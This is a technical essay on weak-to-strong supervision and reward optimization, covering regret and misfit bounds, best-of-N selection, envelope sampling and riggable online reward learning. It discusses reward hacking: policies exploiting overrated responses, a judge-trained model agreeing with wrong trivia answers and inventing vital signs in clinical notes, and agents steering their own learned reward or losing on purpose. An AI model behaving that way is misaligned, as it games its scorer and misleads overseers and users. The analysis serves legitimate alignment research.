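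Both methods evaluate the student's own responses during training, and both use the same teacher. But the second method also uses the teacher's earlier checkpoint, so it has more information. Matching the teacher is also a form of reward maximization, because

−KL(π ‖ π_teacher) = E[log π_teacher(y | x)] − E[log π(y | x)].

The student maximizes the teacher's log-probability plus a term that favours varied responses, so the experiment compares two rewards derived from the same weak model. It shows that the change in the teacher's probabilities was a better reward than the final probabilities, but not that optimization is generally better than imitation.

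The teacher had learned from rewards based on correct answers, so its change carries information that a weak judge might not have. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 6.4 points equals about two problems, although each score is an average over 32 attempts per problem. Other results support the gain. The same student improved from 40.5% to 48.8% on AIME 2025, and a stronger student, Qwen3-4B, improved from 72.5% to 77.6% on AIME 2024.

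A higher average reward also didn't reliably mean higher accuracy. In one comparison, training on responses of up to 6,000 tokens moved a student further in the teacher's direction than training on 2,000 tokens, but led to lower average accuracy on the two AIME sets (45.6% compared with 48.8%). A likely reason is that long responses eventually contain text that neither version of the small model would write, and the ratio of their probabilities for such text can be large without being informative. To limit this problem, the method strengthens the KL penalty when the average reward is positive and weakens it when the average is negative.

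The four pipelines of Osooli and colleagues are a second near-match. The weak model was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and the strong one had 8 billion, and each was trained by either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, the strong model learned to imitate the responses that the weak model preferred. In reinforcement learning, a reward model trained on the weak labels scored the strong model's own responses.

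Osooli and colleagues tested the strong models on a fixed set of 5,000 response pairs with human labels. They measured a model's confidence by comparing the average log-probability per token it gave to each response. The table shows the share of the strong model's errors that were confident while the weak model was unsure. An error counts as confident if the strong model's confidence in the better response was below 0.25, and the weak model counts as unsure if its confidence in that response was between 0.25 and 0.75.

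| Dataset | Weak model's training | Strong model trained by imitation | Strong model trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fine-tuning | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement learning | 0.6% | 45.7% |
| HH-RLHF | Fine-tuning | 2.3% | 16.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement learning | 4.0% | 7.3% |

Reinforcement learning gave the higher share in all four comparisons. This could mean that reinforcement learning makes a strong model more confident in errors its supervisor can't detect.

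However, the strong models were wrong on 47% to 56% of the pairs, about the same as guessing. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to write high-scoring responses, but the policy won't necessarily assign a higher probability to the better of two responses that other models wrote. The test therefore doesn't measure whether the policy's own responses improved. Kenton and colleagues' experiment with a weak mathematics judge is more informative on this point because they checked the policy's own answers.

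The figure of 45.7% also conflicts with the mean and standard deviation that the same paper reports for the strong model's confidence on the 5,000 pairs, which are 0.502 and 0.117. The figure implies that the model's confidence was below 0.25 on at least 21% of all pairs, but with that mean and standard deviation, it could be that low on at most 18%.

These two studies come close to holding the weak supervisor constant while switching from imitation to optimization, but the first also adds an earlier checkpoint, and the second adds a reward model and measures confidence on fixed pairs instead of the quality of new responses.

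### Selecting by an imperfect score

Best-of-N lets researchers study the effect of selection without training a policy. In an informal experiment on competition mathematics, a small language model wrote many solutions to each problem. A classifier trained on about 15,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions then chose the solution it scored highest for each new problem. As the number of candidates grew, the share of correct choices often rose and then fell. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern with some reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Their chi-squared method largely avoided the fall.

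Mathematics suits these experiments because anyone can check the final answer. The policy stays fixed, so any fall in accuracy must come from the scorer's choices. But this design can't show whether reinforcement learning would produce the same errors or make them more common.

The informal experiment also tested a deliberately hostile scorer. Its score was

(1 − ε) · weak score − ε · strong score,

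where the strong score came from a more capable model or from the true answers. Even a small ε sharply reduced the share of correct choices, while the weak scores of the chosen solutions barely fell.

As an invented example, suppose that a correct solution has a weak score of 0.95 and a strong score of 0.9, while an incorrect one has 0.94 and 0.1. With ε = 0.05, the combined scores are about 0.86 and 0.89, so the hostile scorer chooses the incorrect solution, whose weak score is only 0.01 lower. When many solutions have nearly equal weak scores, a small preference for wrong answers can do a lot of harm while barely changing the weak score.

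Developers wouldn't knowingly use such a scorer, so this is a stress test rather than a forecast. It shows how much correctness can vary among solutions to which the weak scorer gives almost the same score. A strong model with the same bias toward wrong answers could do similar harm when writing the solutions, but it would have to produce convincing errors itself.

### Predicting which reward model will train the best policy

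Shang and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs predicts the result of training with it, which would let developers choose a reward model without training a policy on each candidate. They used each of 13 reward models to train four language models of between 1 and 3 billion parameters, with three runs for every combination. The policies wrote their own responses to UltraFeedback prompts, and the reward model under test scored them. A different reward model, not used in training, stood in for the true reward.

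They compared ordinary ranking accuracy with a harm-aware version based on their theory. Ordinary accuracy counts an error whenever the reward model fails to score the preferred response above all the others. The harm-aware version ignores the error if all the other responses score below the starting policy's average, because most such errors are benign under their theory.

The harm-aware version usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 for every language model, and some of the correlations in the study were negative. With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The results therefore give some support to the harm-aware measure, but not enough for a developer to rely on it. They also call for caution in weak-to-strong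 reward modelling, where most experiments measure success by accuracy on fixed pairs.

Shang and colleagues also tried giving less weight to pairs of responses that the starting policy was unlikely to produce. Their theory suggests that errors on very improbable responses do little harm, at least early in training. The weighting didn't consistently improve the predictions, so these errors are probably not the main reason accuracy is such a poor guide.

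Another of their experiments tested whether a less informative reward can sometimes train a better policy. Each prompt gave Qwen3-1.7B two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half credit for each constraint, and the other gave credit only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, half credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward led it to learn both. For some other pairs, the model learned both quickly with half credit and failed with the stricter reward. The better choice depended on what the model could already do, which a test of the reward function on fixed responses would not reveal.

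## Joining the two bodies of theory: what carries over and what is missing

The misfit theorem bounds a reward model's average error, and the regret theorems assume such a bound. A single substitution therefore joins them, although no published theorem seems to do this for weak labels. Treating reinforcement learning itself as a projection gives a second connection. Both connections follow from published results in a few steps, but they leave large gaps.

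### From misfit to regret

The combined bound covers a pipeline with three steps.

1. The reference policy writes responses to a fixed collection of prompts, and the weak supervisor gives each response a numerical score.
2. A strong reward model learns to match the scores. Suppose the functions it can learn form a convex set that contains the true reward, and training finds the best fit. By the theorem of Charikar and colleagues, its average squared error on such responses is at most the weak supervisor's error minus the misfit.
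3. The developer freezes the reward model and trains a policy to maximize its scores under a chi-squared penalty. By the argument of Huang and colleagues, the regret is at most 2√(C(π\*) · ε²), where ε² is the reward model's error and C(π\*) is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy.

Together these give

regret ≤ 2 · √( C(π\*) · (weak error − misfit) ).

If the weak error is 0.04 and the misfit is 0.03, the reward model's error is at most 0.01. The table leaves out the factor of 2.

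| C(π\*) | Bound using the weak scores directly | Bound using the strong reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more is vacuous. At C = 100 the bound is vacuous even though the student has removed three quarters of the error, and restoring the factor of 2 makes it vacuous at C = 25 as well. Only the reference policy itself has a coefficient of 1, so the bound in the C = 1 row guarantees only that optimization won't leave the policy much worse than it was at the start.

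Better generalization reduces the reward model's error but not C, the other factor under the square root. If C rises from 25 to 100, keeping the bound at 0.5 requires the reward model's error to fall to 0.0025. With a weak error of 0.04, that requires a misfit of 0.0375.

Best-of-N gains less from the same reward model. With the best choice of N, its bound scales as ε^(2/3). Cutting the squared error to a quarter therefore lowers the bound by about 37%, compared with 50% for the chi-squared method, and raises the best N by a factor of only about 1.6.

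The closest published result is in *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which fits a reward model to numerical rewards for several responses per prompt, bounds its squared error, and uses coverage to turn this into a regret bound. But its labels are the true reward plus noise that averages to zero, and a weak supervisor's errors don't average to zero. The regret bound also includes a misspecification error, the average squared distance between the true reward and the nearest function the model can learn. If weak scores replace the true reward, this distance is the misfit. A larger misspecification error raises the regret bound, whereas a larger misfit means a larger gain in the misfit theorem, because the model should learn the true reward but should not learn to reproduce the weak scores.

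Lee and colleagues' observation that only reward differences between responses to the same prompt affect which response a policy should give also carries over directly. If a weak supervisor overrates every answer to a medical question by 0.2, its squared error on those answers is 0.04, but this does no harm. Lee and colleagues therefore measure error after subtracting each prompt's average, and they study a method that fits score differences. The misfit theorem still holds, because a convex set stays convex when each function's prompt averages are subtracted. The true reward then only has to be learnable up to an amount that depends on the prompt. However, for linear reward models, Lee and colleagues find that fitting differences removes the bias from prompt-level errors but can increase the variance.

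With preference labels, the misfit bound limits errors in probabilities, which must be converted into errors in rewards before the regret bound can be applied. The conversion is poor when one response is much better than the other. Reward differences of 4 and 6 correspond to preference probabilities of 98.2% and 99.8%, so a large error in reward barely changes the labels.

The combined bound also uses only the size of the reward model's error. Under the misfit theorem's assumptions, that error is the difference between two learnable functions, which limits where it can be large, so the bound can be tightened. In the earlier example with two inputs, the student could learn only multiples of (1, 3), so its error was also a multiple of (1, 3). Suppose the inputs are two responses that the reference policy gives 90% and 10% of the time. A policy that always gives the rarer one has a coverage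 coefficient of 10, so the coverage inequality limits the reward model's average error under that policy to √(10 × 0.0405) = 0.64. But the square of any multiple of (1, 3) is exactly five times as large on the rarer response as it is on average under the reference policy. This lowers the limit to √(5 × 0.0405) = 0.45, which is the actual error.

A theory that measured coverage through the reward model's features could be much less pessimistic than one that measures it response by response. It might even avoid the lower bound that Huang and colleagues prove for algorithms that use no information about the structure of the error.

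### Reinforcement learning as a projection

In the combined bound, all the weak-to-strong generalization happens during reward model training. But it could also happen in the policy, when a strong model maximizes weak scores directly.

As noted earlier, maximizing scores under a KL penalty projects π_score, the policy proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂/β), onto the policies that the network can produce. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) restates the identity behind this. The logarithm of π_score is log π_ref + r̂/β − log Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Putting this into the definition of the KL divergence and multiplying by β gives

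β · KL(π ‖ π_score) = β · log Z − ( E[r̂] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ).

The bracketed expression is the penalized score that training maximizes. Because β · log Z doesn't depend on π, the policy with the highest penalized score is the one closest to π_score.

The misfit inequality of Mulgund and Pabbaraju then applies if the available policies form a convex set that contains π_true, the policy that the same formula gives for the true reward:

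KL(π_true ‖ π) ≤ KL(π_true ‖ π_score) − KL(π ‖ π_score).

The last term is the misfit, and the guaranteed gain is zero if the network can represent π_score exactly. The result also depends on the training method. Fine-tuning the model on samples from π_score minimizes the forward divergence, KL(π_score ‖ π), and Yao and colleagues explain why the proof doesn't extend to that case.

Neural policies don't form a convex set, and a small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a prompt has three responses with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reference policy gives them equal probability. The policy has one parameter, a, and its logits are a, 0 and −a, which is enough to represent π_true for any β. The weak scores are 0.76, 0 and 0.80, so the scorer slightly prefers the worst response to the best. With β = 0.2, π_score gives the responses probabilities of about 45%, 1% and 54%.

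No value of a makes the first and third responses both likely and the second unlikely. The closest policy in the class gives the third response about 97% of the time. Its true reward is about 0.01, compared with 0.45 for π_score. Projection makes a mildly wrong target much worse here, even though the policy class contains π_true.

Allowing averages of policies would remove the non-convexity and prevent this harm, but it can also remove the gain. In this example, the right average of two available policies reproduces π_score, so the misfit is zero and the policy copies the scorer's preferences.

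A single language model that replaced such an average would have to infer from the text so far which of the two policies is probably generating it. A very flexible network may approximate this inference well, but it is also more likely to be able to represent π_score.

The size of the penalty creates another difficulty. The first term on the right of the inequality equals

log E[ exp((r̂ − r\*)/β) ] − E[ (r̂ − r\*)/β ],

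with both averages taken over responses from π_true. Errors enter through an exponential, and a small β magnifies the largest overestimates most. To turn the divergence into a statement about reward, we can use Pinsker's inequality. For rewards between 0 and 1, it limits the difference between two policies' average rewards to √(KL/2).

Here are the results for the three-type example with rare exploits, assuming that the network can represent every policy and the misfit is zero.

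| β | True reward of π_true | KL(π_true ‖ π_score) | Limit on the loss of true reward | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.018 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 0.79 |

The guarantee is tight when the penalty is strong, but π_true is then a poor target because it stays near the reference policy. A weak penalty makes the guarantee vacuous. The useful values of β lie in between, and finding them requires knowledge of the scorer's errors.

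### Accurate scores on the responses the policy reaches

A full theory would need several things that these two bounds lack. An exact formula helps to show where. For any trained policy π̂,

regret = underrating of π\* + score shortfall + overrating of π̂.

The underrating is the average of r\* − r̂ over the comparison policy's responses, and the overrating is the average of r̂ − r\* over the trained policy's responses. The score shortfall is the comparison policy's average score minus the trained policy's. For best-of-N with N = 1,000 in the three-type example, and a comparison policy that always gives good responses, the underrating is 0, the score shortfall is −0.126 and the overrating is 0.632, which add up to a regret of 0.506. All the regret comes from overrating, which depends on responses that were very rare when the reward model was trained.

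A full theory therefore has to control the scorer's error on the trained policy's responses. One way is to choose more carefully which responses get labels. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study a developer who can buy a limited number of true labels to correct a scorer before optimization. The developer draws the responses to be labelled from a distribution ρ. In the notation used here, the regret, measured in true reward minus the KL penalty, is at most

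(1/2β) · K(ρ) · (variance of the corrected scorer's error under ρ).

The coverage factor K(ρ) compares ρ with the policies that maximize the corrected score, the true reward, or any weighted average of the two. It is the largest ratio of a response's probability under one of these policies to its probability under ρ.

Dandapanthula and colleagues choose ρ to minimize the worst case of this factor. For each response, they take the highest probability that any plausible reward function would lead a policy to give it, then rescale these values to sum to 1. A developer can sample from the resulting distribution, which they call the envelope, by training a policy on the uncorrected scorer and accepting its rarer responses at higher rates. The method assumes that the true reward is close to the current scorer, an assumption they say developers typically can't verify.

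The simplified model has one good response and K bad ones that the scorer overrates, and the base model gives a bad response with total probability δ. If the labels are on the base model's own responses, about (K/δ) · log K of them are needed to make the scorer safe. With the envelope as ρ, about K · log K labels are enough, and no other choice of ρ improves on this by more than a constant factor.

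Their experiments are consistent with this. In one, a judge rewarded a model for agreeing with users' wrong answers to trivia questions. Optimizing for the judge's scores raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 corrective labels on the base model's answers, but 256 labels from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%.

In the other experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes, and the judge rewarded completeness. The team revised the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes from the base model, then trained a policy. That policy invented three or more vital signs in 19.8% of its notes, up from 1.6%. When the team instead used eight notes from the envelope, the figure was 1.0%. A stronger language model supplied the reference labels here, so physicians might have disagreed with some of them.

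Weak labels wouldn't necessarily bring the same benefit. Suppose exploits make up 0.1% of the reference policy's responses and the weak scorer overrates each by 1. For a policy that gives only exploits, the largest probability ratio is 1,000 and the weak error is 0.001. If the developer collects labels on an even mixture of reference responses and exploits, the ratio falls to about 2, but the weak error rises to about 0.5. The product of the ratio and the error is 1 in both cases. The misfit theorem applies to the mixture too, so collecting labels there helps only if the strong reward model corrects a larger share of the error.

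The simplified model and the trivia experiment also leave out generalization, since each label corrects the score of only one response. The expansion theorems suggest that a strong reward model might learn about many similar exploits from a few labels, but no theorem yet gives the resulting reduction in the number of labels needed.

To test a theory's prediction, a developer could save checkpoints during reinforcement learning, obtain true labels for each checkpoint's responses, and compare the reward model's error on those responses with the predicted error. Le and colleagues took a step in this direction by testing on unfamiliar data, but other models and people wrote the responses in those datasets.

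### Which errors the policy can find

Coverage bounds allow for the worst policy at a given distance from the reference policy, whether or not training could produce it. A sharper theory would bound the overrating only over policies that training can reach in the available time. Shang and colleagues' result on improbable errors is a start, but for a training run of useful length it holds only if the errors are extremely rare.

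Training can also fail to find good responses. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which the base model is twice as likely to give a second response as the optimal one, and spreads the remaining probability over responses with zero reward. Coverage is good at the start. As training moves probability away from the zero-reward responses, the optimal response becomes exponentially rare relative to the second one. The average reward rises throughout this phase, so the reward curve doesn't reveal the problem. This failure appears in the regret formula as a score shortfall, which a bound for the exact maximizer leaves out.

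Researchers could test a theory of this kind with planted errors. Egashira and colleagues showed that the starting frequency of a trigger phrase affects whether a model learns to exploit it. A follow-up experiment could plant otherwise similar errors at frequencies from one in ten to one in a million and record when, if ever, each becomes common. The theory should predict those times from the starting policy and the scores.

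### Capability that corrects labels and finds exploits

A more capable model changes both bounds. It can probably represent the true reward more closely, which lowers the reward model's error. It also gives good responses more often, which lowers C(π\*). But it may copy the weak scores more easily, which reduces the misfit, and it may be capable of more kinds of exploit. The misfit theorem describes capability as a set of learnable functions, while the regret theorems describe it as a set of response probabilities. Neither theory connects these two descriptions, although both may apply to the same network.

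Model size alone is unlikely to connect the two bodies of theory. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on Llama and Qwen models under three kinds of weak supervision. The Llama models reached perfect training reward faster and kept more varied outputs, yet generalized poorly. They tended to reach correct answers through reasoning that didn't justify them, which the paper interprets as memorization. Fine-tuning on explicit reasoning before reinforcement learning allowed generalization in all three settings, but fine-tuning on the same prompts without the reasoning did not. How quickly a model reaches high training reward is therefore a poor sign of whether it has learned the task.

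An experiment could separate the effects of reward model size and policy size by varying them independently. Researchers could train reward models of several sizes on the same weak labels, use each to train policies of several sizes, and measure true reward for every combination. A useful theory would predict when a larger reward model makes up for a larger policy. Before training, researchers could also measure how well each model's reasoning supports its answers, then check whether this predicts true reward better than size does.

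### Limits on extreme errors

The two bounds require different assumptions about very large errors. The combined bound uses only the average squared error, so it allows a heavy tail as long as that average is finite. The average is finite if the probability of an error larger than t falls as 1/t³, but infinite if it falls as 1/t², in which case the bound gives no guarantee.

The projection bound needs much more, because π_score exists only if the average of exp(r̂/β) under the reference policy is finite. For heavy-tailed scores, this average is infinite for every β. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail completely in this case. Adjusting β during training to hold the divergence near a target, as they note developers often do, doesn't help here, because policies with enormous scores and no gain in true reward exist at any divergence above zero.

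Real scorers usually have a limited range, which rules out infinite averages but still allows errors large enough to matter. The finite-sample version of the misfit bound assumes a limited range, so extending the theory to heavier tails would also require replacing the part of the proof that uses this assumption.

Because true labels are harder to obtain than scores, a practical test would score a very large sample of reference responses and obtain true labels only for those at the top. If the average overrating keeps growing as the score cutoff rises, further search is dangerous. The sample must be large to rule out rare exploits. Finding none among 3,000 random responses gives 95% confidence that exploits make up less than about one in 1,000 responses. Reaching the same confidence for one in a million takes about 3 million responses.

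### Labels that depend on the policy

Collecting new labels on the policy's latest responses improves coverage of the current policy, but it also lets the policy affect what the reward model learns.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn a reward function while maximizing it. In its main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. The child can earn a reward of 10 with the banker goal and 1 with the doctor goal.

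They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so the agent's actions can reveal it but can't change it. They call a process unriggable if the expected reward function at the end is the same for every policy the agent might follow. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't always hold. Which conditions are met depends on the child's prior beliefs about the parents.

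| What the child believes | Uninfluenceable? | Unriggable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and each answer is equally likely | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin flip | No | Yes |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | No | No |

In the last case, the child chooses its own goal by choosing which parent to ask. It would ask the mother even if that reduced its score by 1 point under either goal, because 9 is more than 1. But if its goal were fixed, asking the father would be better, whichever goal it had. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions makes the optimal agent accept a guaranteed loss of this kind.

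An unriggable learning process can still be unsafe. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two goals, so that it wants its opponent to win. The swap leaves the chance of each goal at one half, so the process is still unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process has the same expected reward functions as some uninfluenceable process over a larger set of possible environments. However, those reward functions may not be the ones the designer wanted.

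Weak-to-strong training can create a riggable process even when the weak scorer never changes. In the earlier example, the reward model can learn only multiples of (1, 3), and the weak scores for two responses are 1.3 and 3. If the policy gives both responses equally often while the developer collects labels, the reward model learns 1.03 times (1, 3). If the policy gives the first response 99% of the time, the reward model learns 1.275 times (1, 3), and the second response's score rises from 3.09 to about 3.83, although its true reward is 3.

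A reward model that could copy the weak scores exactly would learn 1.3 and 3 in both cases. The inability to copy the supervisor makes a gain possible in the misfit theorem, but it also lets the policy steer the learned reward. Ordinary RLHF doesn't reward a policy for its effect on later reward models, so the policy has no direct incentive to exploit this. Training a policy across several rounds for its final score would create one.

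Armstrong and colleagues propose using the reward function that the agent would have learned under some fixed default policy. They tested this remedy in a small grid world based on the career example, where the mother's answer counts as correct. When both parents would say "doctor", an ordinary learner avoided asking and went for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by the reward function it had learned, but its true reward was −0.1, compared with 0.9 for the learner with the remedy. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary learner asked the father because he was nearer, and its true reward averaged 2.45. The learner with the remedy walked further to ask the mother and averaged 5.0.

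The default for a reward model is to label only the reference policy's responses. This is fixed-label training again, and it provides few labels on exploits. Envelope sampling is a possible compromise, because the developer fixes the distribution before the final policy begins training.

Researchers can measure how far the policy shifts the learned reward by training two reward models from the same starting point. The same weak scorer labels the data for both, but one model is trained on the reference policy's responses and the other on an optimized policy's. The shift is the difference between the two models' scores on a shared set of responses, beyond the usual variation between training runs.

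### A guarantee in true reward

Low average error, low KL divergence and small regret in a penalized reward are all useful intermediate results, but a developer needs to know whether the policy has become better. Using the reference policy as the comparison in the formula for regret gives

gain in true reward = gain in score − increase in overrating.

The developer can measure the gain in score directly. A weak-to-strong theorem for reward optimization would have to show that overrating increases by less than this gain, using only quantities available without true labels. The combined bound doesn't meet this standard, because it contains the weak supervisor's true error. The projection bound doesn't either, because it contains a divergence from a policy that nobody can compute without the true reward.

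Mathematics and programming tasks with reliable automatic checkers are a good place to test such a theorem. Researchers would hide the checker's results, calculate the guaranteed true reward before training, and compare it with the checked reward at every checkpoint. The guarantee should never exceed the checked reward. To be useful, it should also exceed the reference policy's reward, which a developer can get without optimizing.
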